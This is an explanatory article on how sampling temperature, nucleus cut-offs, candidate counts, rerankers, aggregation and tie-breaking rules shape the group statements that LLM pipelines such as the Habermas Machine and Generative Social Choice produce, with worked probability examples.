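# How sampling settings and candidate selection change the statement an AI writes for a group

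## How an AI system turns many opinions into one statement

An aggregation pipeline is software that takes the written opinions of a group and returns one text, the group statement, meant to represent everyone in it. Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, made such pipelines practical because they can work with free prose, whereas a poll needs fixed answers. The best-known pipeline is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Pipelines of this kind write several versions of the statement and keep one. The writing is partly random, and sometimes the selection is too, so the same opinions can produce a different group statement on another run.

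*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions in which small groups of UK residents, typically five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a paragraph in private. The paragraphs averaged 65 words and usually gave a position with a reason for it. The Habermas Machine used them to generate statements that the whole group might endorse.

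A group statement can leave out disagreement among the opinions it is based on. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier DeepMind system, includes an example with three opinions on lowering speed limits. One person wanted lower limits in built-up areas and no change elsewhere. Another wanted lower limits generally, because of pollution and road deaths. The third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits near schools. The system's statement called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about driving too fast. That is a reasonable summary, but a statement asking for lower limits in built-up areas would have represented the three opinions at least as well. The steps between the opinions and the final statement determine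 which of the two a group gets.

### The steps in order

The question and all the opinions go into one prompt, the text that a language model continues. The model generates several candidate statements from it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A second model, the reranker, then takes one person's opinion and one candidate and outputs a number that predicts how much that person would agree with the candidate. Bakker and colleagues trained their reranker on people's ratings of candidates, so that it learned to predict which of two candidates a person with a given opinion would prefer.

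Five people and sixteen candidates make a table of eighty such predictions, all made before anyone in the group has read a candidate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this table a "will matrix" and notes that the Habermas Machine infers it, while some other tools ask people for it directly.

An aggregation rule turns the table into one ranking for the group, and the top candidate becomes the group statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure as a simulated election in which one model supplies the candidates and another supplies the votes. In the paper's protocol, participants then rank a few of the winning statements themselves and write critiques of the top-ranked one. The system repeats the same steps with those critiques in the prompt.

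### How the model draws a candidate

A language model does not pick a whole statement at once. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the decoding software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw settles the next token. That token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The probability of a complete statement is therefore a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

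Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a twenty-token passage can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no probability, but many are sensible. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a 95 percent chance at each of 100 steps. The chance that a run picks the most likely token every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Two runs will therefore almost never share their exact wording, so it is more interesting to ask whether they share a position.

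A single token can decide that. Say a candidate so far reads "The voting age should", and only three continuations have any real chance: "stay" with a score of 2, "fall" with 1 and "depend" with 0. The temperature, *T*, is a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here *uᵢ* is the score of token *i*. The same three scores give quite different odds at different temperatures:

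| Temperature | "stay" | "fall" | "depend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature makes the model choose lower-ranked tokens more often, without changing the order in which the tokens rank. At a temperature of 0.5, roughly one candidate statement in nine takes a word that leads towards a lower voting age, and at 2 nearly one in three does. The model then builds the rest of the statement on that word.

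Most systems also cut off the unlikely end of the list. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling after finding that plain sampling from the models of the time drifted into nonsense. They attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together add up to a sizeable risk at every step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a cut-off *p*, drops the rest, and rescales. With *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "stay" and "fall" together reach 91 percent, so "depend" is dropped and the other two rescale to 73.1 and 26.9 percent. At a temperature of 2, if the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, the first two reach only 81 percent, so "depend" is kept at 18.6 percent. Reconstructing the odds therefore requires knowing the cut-off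 as well as the temperature.

Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which is equivalent to letting the temperature *T* approach zero. Sixteen greedy candidates from one prompt would therefore be identical, apart from occasional differences caused by numerical error, and the reranker would have nothing to choose between. A pipeline that improves its statement by selection needs some variety among the candidates, and random sampling is the usual way to get it.

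### From individual scores to a group score

Once the reranker has scored the candidates, some formula has to turn several people's scores into one number per candidate. Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues use the isoelastic family, in which one parameter, α, sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1 = \sqrt[n]{u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n}$$

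Here *uᵢ* is the predicted agreement of person *i*, and *n* is the number of people. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 it is the *n*th root of the product, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. As α goes to infinity it becomes the minimum, so only the least satisfied person counts. This last case is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

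Take two candidates and three people, with predicted agreement on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.00 | 84 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 100 | 4 |

The mean selects A, which delights two people and annoys the third. The product and the minimum both select B, which is acceptable to everyone. The choice switches somewhere between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, and a group is unlikely to have a considered view on which side of that point it falls.

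All of this treats one person's 6 as equal to another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call that assumption questionable and say it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike something. The Habermas Machine therefore converts the scores into rankings and combines them with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. In the example, two of the three people rank A above B, so A wins no matter how strongly the third person dislikes it.

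### Where chance and unstated choices enter

The statement an AI system writes for a group depends partly on chance, which differs from run to run, and partly on settings that stay fixed because somebody chose them, perhaps without noticing. Chance or choice can affect the statement at seven points in the pipeline, described here in order from the prompt onwards.

1. The order of the opinions in the prompt. Somebody's paragraph has to come first. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one for, one against, one neutral), each set in all six orders. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews came out closer to whichever article stood first. The effect was modest: position explained about 4 to 7 percent of the variance, and measures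 of shared wording and factual consistency showed nothing significant. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) also found that speaking order affected how well summaries of debates covered a speaker, and an instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this. Five short paragraphs are a lighter load than a parliamentary debate, so the effect may well be smaller there.

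2. Token sampling. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled text is repeatable if the operator fixes the state of the random number generator, along with the model, the prompt, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. This is useful for audits. It leaves the other possible statements exactly as probable as they were, though, and a fixed seed just returns the same one of them each time.

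3. The number of candidates. The reranker can only pick from what the sampling happened to produce. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, ask whether the 16 samples behind a Habermas Machine statement are enough, and their answer depends on how strict a guarantee the group wants.

4. The reranker. It can be wrong about people, and it can be inconsistent. On the first problem, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared the ratings that general-purpose models gave to summaries of public opinion with the ratings that people gave. The correlations never exceeded 0.4, and a smaller model trained for the task reached about 0.48. An error of this sort may repeat on every run, in which case it shifts the result without making it any less stable. Inconsistency is a separate matter, and it arises when the reranker is a chatbot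 that samples its verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reran model judges four times on the same 200 items, and their agreement scores varied with a standard deviation between 0.011 and 0.024. Those judges were marking proofs, where there is a right answer. Predicting a stranger's opinion is probably less stable, if anything.

5. The aggregation rule. It can change the winner while every opinion, candidate and score stays put. Even the scale matters. If scores start at zero, the product lets any one person's zero sink a candidate, and on a scale from 1 to 7 nobody has that power.

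6. Ties. Lower the third person's predicted agreement with candidate A from 2 to 1, and both candidates average 4.67. The mean now has no opinion on the matter, and the tie-breaking rule decides. That rule could be a coin toss or simply the order in which the candidates sit in memory.

7. The serving hardware. Even greedy decoding can give different text for the same prompt, because, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, rounding depends on which other requests the machine is processing in the same batch, and a tiny difference can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores.

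### Spread at fixed settings and the effect of a setting

A rerun is a fresh run of the pipeline, without a fixed seed, that keeps the same opinions in the same order, the same two models, temperature, cut-off and number of candidates, and the same aggregation and tie-breaking rules. The outcome distribution gives the probability that a rerun returns each possible group statement. Exact wording almost never repeats, so in practice it makes sense to sort the statements into kinds, such as "keep the voting age at 18" and "lower it for local elections".

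A setting effect is the change in that distribution when somebody changes a setting. It is easy to confuse with the variation between reruns at the same setting. For example, if the pipeline returns "keep" in 70 percent of reruns and "lower" in 30 percent at a temperature of 1, and the split is 90 to 10 at 0.5, the setting effect is a shift of 20 percentage points. Someone who runs the pipeline once at each temperature will get two statements that differ in kind 34 percent of the time. But two runs at a temperature of 1 will differ 42 percent of the time. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore close to worthless here, and any claim that a setting changed the group's statement needs many reruns at each setting.

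The spread at a given temperature also depends heavily on the model. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put the same strategic games to several models five times each at a temperature of 1.0. All five answers agreed in 92.7 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.4 percent for GPT-5 and 48.1 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Picking a move in a game is a much narrower task than writing a statement, so these percentages don't carry over to group statements. They do suggest that one can tell little about a pipeline's stability from a temperature of 1.0 without knowing which model it uses.

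Chooi and colleagues treat candidates as random draws from a fixed but unknown distribution over statements. The reranker and the aggregation rule then determine which statement is chosen, so the distribution of outcomes can look very different from the distribution of candidates. A kind of statement that makes up one candidate in twenty can still win most reruns if the batch is large enough to contain it and the reranker favours it whenever it appears. The model's most common kind of candidate can also keep losing.

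Most pipelines produce a probability distribution over final statements that nobody designed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) designs this distribution deliberately. Blair and Larson represent the possible token sequences as a tree, compute the lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of the participants' expected utilities, and then sample tokens so that each statement appears with exactly the probability the lottery gives it. They prove that no subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability. For instance, two people out of five could not assign 40 percent of the probability to statements of their choice in a way that left one of them better off and neither worse off. The guarantee applies to the lottery as a whole, so the statement a group receives may still suit some members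 far better than others. For groups that want a single text without a lottery, Blair and Larson use a search that tries to maximise the utility of the least satisfied member, but they have no comparable proof for this method.

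## What published systems say about their settings

The earliest of these systems has the most complete account of its sampling. Bakker and colleagues generated sixteen candidate statements with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1 and a nucleus cut-off of 0.8. They scored the candidates with a reranker also built on Chinchilla and kept the candidate with the highest expected welfare. Participants saw a waiting page for 20 to 120 seconds during this process. The need to keep waits short limits how many candidates a live session can use in practice, which may partly explain the choice of sixteen.

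A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the nucleus cut-off of 0.8 made sampling less random than the temperature alone would make it. When a token has at least an 80 percent chance, the cut-off excludes all the others, so the model always picks that token. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 95 percent favourite at each, every run would follow the favourite at every step, compared with about 0.6 percent of runs without the cut-off. Someone who copies this system's temperature but not its cut-off will get noticeably more varied candidates.

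Bakker and colleagues also shuffled the opinions for each candidate, to vary the candidates and reduce the influence of the order. Five opinions have 120 possible orders, so a batch of sixteen candidates covers only a fraction of them. Shuffling makes the order another source of chance, whereas a fixed order would favour the same person in every candidate. A rerun of this system should therefore shuffle the opinions for each candidate too.

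The study compared three generators. The first used a plain prompt without examples. The second was a version of Chinchilla trained further on candidates that participants had rated well. The third used prompts with worked examples. For each prompt, the software also drew three examples at random from the ten best-ranked earlier candidates of each group size, so every candidate came from its own prompt.

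### The Habermas Machine and its public code

Tessler and colleagues kept Chinchilla and the batch of sixteen but changed the selection. Their reranker, a smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, gives every candidate a score *r* for each participant. They trained it on people's rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers candidate A to candidate B:

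$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 1 between a person's predicted scores for two statements corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the person prefers the higher-scored one, and a gap of 0.01 is practically a coin toss. The machine then turns each person's scores into a ranking, which drops the gaps, so the near coin toss counts as much as a strong preference in the simulated election. A very small change in the scores can therefore flip a person's simulated vote and occasionally change the winner.

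Chooi and colleagues describe voting at two levels, and that election is the first. The software runs the whole procedure four times, which gives four winners from four separate batches of 16 candidates. The participants then rank those four, and the Schulze method picks one from their actual rankings. The chosen statement is therefore one of 64 candidates, 60 of which the participants never see. "Sixteen candidates" and "four candidates" are both correct descriptions of the Habermas Machine, but they refer to different stages. The four winners also show the group the results of four runs of the software on its own opinions, though four is far too few to estimate an outcome distribution.

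Tessler and colleagues give no temperature, cut-off, tie-breaking rule or seed in their *Science* article, and refer readers to the supplementary materials for further details of the machine. Using the values from the 2022 paper would be a guess, even though the two papers share several authors and a base model. The tie-breaking rule could matter because, if one of five participants drops out, the remaining four can split two against two.

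Second-hand descriptions of a system can differ from the original article. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, each participant first ranks statements on an unrelated issue, and the developers train a personal reranker on those rankings. In the original article, which is the better authority here, Tessler and colleagues describe a single reranker, trained on a dataset of rankings, that takes a participant's opinion as input. A personal reranker could learn how someone tends to judge statements in general, while the single reranker has only a paragraph or so from the participant to go on, plus a critique in the second round.

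Blair and Larson ran the public code for the Habermas Machine as a baseline for their own method. They used four candidates, because that is the default in the code's example, along with one round of critiques and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Someone who follows the example will select from a quarter as many candidates as the published machine did in each run, but could still say in good faith that the statement came from the Habermas Machine.

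Replacing the trained models with a prompted one also changes the procedure. Tessler and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla system with a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, and found evidence that the fine-tuned system performed better. Gemini 1.5 is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would perform better today. It does suggest that readers can't reliably predict what a procedure will produce from its name.

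### Systems that return several statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for producing a slate, a short list of statements meant to represent a population in proportion. In the pilot, 100 US residents answered questions about abortion, and the system returned five statements, one for every twenty people. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them from 0 to 6. For each candidate, the software finds the twentieth-highest predicted rating among the people who don't have a statement yet. It keeps the candidate for which this rating is highest, assigns it to the twenty people with the highest predicted ratings, and starts again with the rest.

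Fish and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the prompts that generate statements. They report no nucleus cut-off in their main text. If they applied none, their system could choose unlikely tokens that Bakker and colleagues' system excludes at the same temperature. In an earlier version of the paper, they used an older GPT-4 model.

The number of candidates in this system changes from round to round. In the first round, the software sorts people into five clusters and forms four smaller groups, each built around a randomly chosen participant. It generates one statement for each cluster and group, which makes nine candidates. The number of clusters falls by one in every round, but unused candidates stay in the pool, so the fifth round can have as many as 31 to choose from. Fish and colleagues dropped any text that GPT-4o returned in the wrong format, which made the pool slightly smaller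 in those cases.

Randomness also affects the process before GPT-4o writes anything. To place people in clusters, the software draws 50 points at random from summaries of their answers and has the model rate how closely each person aligns with each point. A different draw could put different people in the same cluster, and so combine different opinions in a prompt. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove this variation unless the random draws were also fixed.

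GPT-4o's predicted rating is a single token, so the software can read the probability of every rating and calculate a weighted average. If a person has a 60 percent chance of giving a 4 and a 40 percent chance of giving a 5, the predicted rating is 4.4. Fish and colleagues prefer this average to the most likely whole number partly because it reduces ties when the software decides which people a statement represents. It should also make ties between candidates rarer. The paper's main text has no rule for breaking the ties that remain.

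Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, let statements differ in length and gave every participant an equal share of a word budget. With 80 people and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a 20-word statement needs at least ten supporters. Their software, PROSE, starts with a high standard for what counts as support and lowers it step by step. At each step it gathers many candidate statements, including earlier ones that still fit the budget, and selects the one with the most predicted supporters.

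Ties are more likely with counts of supporters than with decimal ratings, because counts are whole numbers. Two statements with eleven supporters each are tied, however enthusiastic those supporters are. The published pseudocode selects the statement with the highest count and has no rule for breaking ties. In many programming languages, the standard function for finding a maximum returns the first of several equal items. If PROSE works that way, it would select whichever tied statement the software happened to store first.

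Boehmer and colleagues are more exact about the model, naming a dated version, GPT-4o-2024-11-20. They used one configuration for all four of their datasets, so the settings were not adjusted for each dataset until the slate looked good. The time and tokens required may partly explain why they present only one slate per dataset. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens. Fifty reruns on a single dataset would have taken 26 to 54 hours, although faster models have since made this much less of an obstacle.

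### The settings side by side

A dash in the table means the setting does not appear in the paper's main text or, for the 2022 system, in the appendix's description of the sampling. It may still appear in supplements, other appendices or code.

| System | Model | Temperature | Nucleus cut-off | Candidates | Reranker | Aggregation rule | Tie rule | Seed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
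| DeepMind system, 2022 | Chinchilla 70B | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | Fine-tuned Chinchilla | Highest expected welfare | – | – | – |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Fine-tuned Chinchilla 70B | – | – | 16 | Fine-tuned Chinchilla 1.4B | Schulze method | – | – | 4, then a vote by participants |
| Public Habermas Machine code, as run in 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 4 | – | – | – | 3 different seeds | 3 per question |
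| Abortion pilot | GPT-4o | 1 | – | 9, rising to at most 31 | GPT-4o, average rating | Highest twentieth-best rating | – | – | 1 slate |
| PROSE, 2025 | GPT-4o-2024-11-20 | – | – | Varies | GPT-4o | Most supporters | – | – | 1 slate per dataset |

Temperature is given for two of the five systems, the cut-off for one and a tie-breaking rule for none. Fish and colleagues and Boehmer and colleagues refer readers to appendices for details of their prompts and queries, and Blair and Larson refer them to the public code, so the dashes are not a sign of secrecy. But a reader with only the main text of these papers could not rebuild the pipeline without guessing at settings that affect which statement it produces.

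The reranker column should list the prompt as well as the model, because two scorers that use the same model can rate statements differently. To evaluate PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues built a second scorer, which reasons in writing before it gives a rating. Both scorers use GPT-4o to predict the same people's preferences, yet the correlation between their outputs was relatively low. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the researchers made the second scorer different on purpose. Still, the two sets of scores could easily select different statements, and the entry "GPT-4o" would fit either one.

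The table shows that developers made different choices and often left some of them out of the main text, but it doesn't show how much those choices matter. An unreported tie-breaking rule is harmless if no ties occurred, and changing the temperature may do little if the reranker keeps selecting the same kind of statement. The rows also differ in several settings at once. The public code, as Blair and Larson ran it, used a different model from the original machine and fewer candidates, so nobody can attribute a difference between their statements to the number of candidates alone. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that changes one setting and keeps the rest fixed.

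### Tools for public consultations

The Habermas Machine came closest to a public consultation in a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. Tessler and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, and the groups followed the same procedure as in the other experiments over three weekly one-hour sessions. Every group discussed the same nine questions, which helps in comparing groups. But when two groups receive different statements on, say, the retirement age, the difference could come from their members' opinions or from chance in the sampling. Rerunning the system on each group's opinions would show how much of the difference chance could explain.

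Most of the columns in the table do not apply to Polis and Remesh, two widely used platforms, because participants write the statements themselves and rate the ones other people wrote. Chooi and colleagues explain that both platforms use a "bridging-based ranking", which favours statements with high approval in every cluster of users. This ranking does not need a language model to draft a consensus text, so there is no sampling temperature to report for that step.

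The clusters partly determine which statement is chosen, as the settings do in other systems. Suppose 300 people fall into one cluster and 100 into another. Statement A has 90 percent approval in the large cluster and 40 percent in the small one, while statement B has 70 percent in both. B ranks higher under a bridging rule that compares each statement's lowest approval across clusters. If the software treated everyone as a single cluster, A would rank higher, with 77.5 percent approval overall. So a consultation that ranks statements this way should report how it formed the clusters and how many there were, even though participants wrote every word.

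Data from such platforms can also be used as input to a pipeline. One of the four PROSE datasets comes from a Polis consultation about improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky. Boehmer and colleagues selected 41 participants by hand so that their suggestions would overlap to some extent, and generated a slate from their comments. This was a research exercise on existing data, and the selection probably made common ground easier to find than among everyone who took part. The choice of whose comments to include came before all of the settings in the table.

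*Habermolt* (2026) uses AI agents to represent the participants. Each agent can read all the opinions and may submit a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The agents then rank all the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The number of candidates depends on how often agents find an important position missing, so it is not fixed in advance. The winner is provisional because a new candidate or participant can change which statement leads. A record of the result therefore needs a date and a list of the candidates at that time.

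## How temperature and the number of candidates shift the outcome: the mathematics

In a simplified pipeline, we can calculate how the outcome distribution changes when one setting changes and the rest stay fixed. In this pipeline, the model draws its candidates independently from one distribution. The reranker is noiseless, meaning that it always gives a statement the same score and that the score is right about the group. Real rerankers make errors that matter a great deal, but we start with the noiseless case because it is simpler.

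### The chance that each type wins

Sort the possible statements into types and number the types from worst to best in the reranker's order. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that a single candidate is of type *k* or any worse type, with *F*(0) = 0. With *N* candidates, the chance that type *k* wins is

$$P_N(k) = F(k)^N - F(k-1)^N$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The winner is of type *k* or worse only if all *N* candidates are, which has probability *F*(*k*)^*N*. Subtracting the probability that all *N* are worse than *k* gives the probability that the best one is exactly *k*. The proof assumes that no two outputs have equal scores, but ties within a type don't affect the result here because the winning type is the same either way.

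Suppose a model drafts statements about the voting age. 70 percent of the drafts keep it at 18 (type A), 25 percent keep it at 18 but add more civic education (type B), and 5 percent lower it for local elections only (type C). The reranker ranks C above B and B above A, so *F* is 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. With 16 candidates, C wins with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent.

| Candidates | A wins | B wins | C wins | Two runs return different types |
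|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 24% | 57.4% | 18.5% | 58% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 43.7% | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 3.8% | 96% | 7% |

The last column is the chance that two runs differ, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities in the row. As the number of candidates increases, this chance rises to a peak of 60 percent at three candidates and then falls. The most common winner also changes, from A to B and then, at 14 candidates, to C. In this case, moving from the 16 candidates of the published Habermas Machine to the four in its public example code would cut C's chance of winning from 56 to 18.5 percent, even with the same model, opinions and reranker.

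A type C statement wins any batch that contains one, so at least one of the published machine's four batch winners is type C in 96 percent of sessions, the same figure as for a single batch of 64. The participants' vote then determines whether a type C statement becomes the group statement.

A rare type of statement is likely to appear only in a large batch of candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that reliably finding the best output takes more candidates than 1 divided by that output's probability. For C that means more than 20, since 20 candidates give only a 64 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance takes 59. A type that the model never drafts can't win, however many candidates there are. Blair and Larson make the related objection that pipelines with a vote on finished drafts give the language model a new kind of agenda control.

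The reranker's own measure of success can change little while the outcome changes a lot. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected output beats a fresh single draft at most *N*/(*N* + 1) of the time, a ceiling that rises only from 94 percent at 16 candidates to 98.5 percent at 64. Over the same range, C goes from winning just over half the runs to winning nearly all of them.

The formula requires the drafts to be independent. Suppose C makes up 10 percent of drafts when one person's opinion comes first in the prompt and none under the other order. If the software shuffles the opinions for each candidate, as the 2022 DeepMind system did, C's overall share is 5 percent and it wins 56 percent of runs of 16. If the software shuffles only once per run, C wins 41 percent. The formula also requires a fixed ranking of statements, which the mean, the product and the minimum provide. Under the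 Schulze method, the order of two candidates can depend on which others are in the batch, so the formula is at best an approximation.

### Lowering the temperature

If temperature acted on whole statements, a temperature *T* would raise each statement's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 would square the probabilities before rescaling. If we treat each type as one fixed text for now, squaring 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rescaling gives 88.3, 11.3 and 0.45 percent, so C becomes about eleven times rarer among the drafts.

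| Candidates | C wins, original | C wins, sharpened | Two runs differ, original | Two runs differ, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 45% | 21% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.8% | 58% | 49% |
| 16 | 56% | 7% | 50% | 35% |
| 64 | 96% | 25% | 7% | 38% |

With 16 candidates, lowering the temperature cuts C's chance of winning from 56 to about 7 percent and makes B the usual winner, at 79 percent. Getting C back to 56 percent at the lower temperature would take about 182 candidates. Temperature and the number of candidates therefore have to be judged together.

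When the temperature is lowered, the chance that two runs differ falls from 45 to 21 percent with a single candidate but rises from 7 to 38 percent with 64. At the original temperature, nearly every batch of 64 contains C, so C nearly always wins. At the lower temperature, about three in four batches lack it.

Real temperature only resembles this calculation, because it acts on each token as the model writes. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that sharpening whole texts and applying temperature to each token give different distributions, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Sharpening squares the probability of every complete text and then adds up the squares for texts that begin with a given token, whereas token temperature adds up the probabilities first and squares the total.

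Suppose 60 percent of drafts open with "Keep", which leads to ten equally likely texts, and 40 percent open with "Lower", which leads to only one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the opening probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the share of "Keep" to 69 percent. Whole-text sharpening squares the probability of each complete text instead. The ten "Keep" texts, at 0.06 each, then add up to only 0.036, against 0.16 for the single "Lower" text, so the share of "Keep" falls to 18 percent. In this example, real temperature favours the position that the model can phrase in many ways, and whole-text sharpening works against it.

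Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of the gap for any two next tokens *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{, whole-text sharpening}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{, token temperature}} = e^{(1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(a)-H_\alpha(b))}$$

Here α is 1/*T*, and *H* is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the texts that could follow a token. For ten equally likely texts it is log 10, and for a single certain text it is 0. With α = 2, these values make the right-hand side one tenth, which turns odds of 2.25 to 1 for "Keep" into 0.225 to 1. If the texts after both tokens are equally spread out, the right-hand side is 1 and the odds don't change.

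A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that token temperature and whole-text sharpening can produce distributions with almost no overlap, even for texts of two tokens. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes whole-text sharpening as token temperature plus a correction for what each token leads to. The correction shrinks as the text nears its end, and the two methods are identical on the last token. They are therefore likely to diverge in an opening sentence that commits to a position.

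The figure of 7 percent for C holds for real temperature when a single token settles the type and the text before that token is always the same. The word after "The voting age should" could be such a token. Many statements reach their position over several sentences, though. In those cases the old shares of A, B and C don't determine the new ones, so finding the new shares requires sampling again at the new temperature.

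The formula also favors high temperatures, but real models may stop writing sensible statements well before the temperature reaches 2. At 2, the formula flattens the distribution over whole texts instead of sharpening it. C then makes up 14 percent of drafts and wins 92 percent of runs of 16. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. They measured how much probability stayed on plausible tokens, defined as the top tokens that together held 90 percent of the unmodified model's probability. The share was 100 percent at 0.3, 98 percent at 0.8 and 87 percent at 1.5. Two AI judges each ranked the text written at 1.5 last on at least 499 of the 500 prompts.

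The loss at 1.5 was probably larger than 13 points. Parupudi and colleagues calculated it from the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step, but at that temperature 88 percent of the tokens the model chose were outside those 200. A nucleus cut-off would remove much of this tail of unlikely tokens, and newer models may be less affected. Unusable drafts also take up places in the batch. If on average half of the 16 candidates are gibberish and the reranker puts them last, C wins 33 percent of runs, about the same as with eight good candidates.

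### Which statements count as common ground

So far, the best statement has been the one the reranker ranks highest. Chooi and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on any one reranker or aggregation rule, which is that no part of the group should have good reason to veto the statement. They build on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this concept, every coalition, meaning any subset of the group, can veto a share of the alternatives proportional to the coalition's size.

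Take a group of *n* people and a coalition *T*. The coalition blocks a statement *a* if there is a set *S* of statements such that every member of *T* prefers everything in *S* to *a*, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Here |*T*| is the number of people in the coalition and μ(*S*) is the probability that a single draft from the model falls in *S*. With ε = 0, a coalition of 30 percent of the group can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in *S* to it and *S* accounts for more than 70 percent of the drafts. A positive ε makes blocking harder. The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block at that ε. A positive ε is necessary because, with infinitely many possible statements, the core at ε = 0 can be empty, for example if everyone always prefers a rarer statement to the one proposed.

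The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it. Smaller values are better, and 0 means that no coalition can block the statement even under the strict rule.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) opens with an example that shows how the veto core differs from majority rule. Of 100 people, 60 rank X above Y and Y above Z, and the other 40 rank Y above Z and Z above X. If the model drafts each of the three a third of the time, Y and Z together make up 0.667 of the drafts. The 40 prefer both to X, and 0.667 exceeds 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so they can block X even though it is the majority's favourite. X's critical epsilon is the margin, 0.067. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so the threshold for blocking Z is 0 and its critical epsilon is 0.333. Nobody can block Y, because the 60 who prefer X to it would need X to make up more than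 0.40 of the drafts, and it makes up only 0.333. Y is also everyone's first or second choice.

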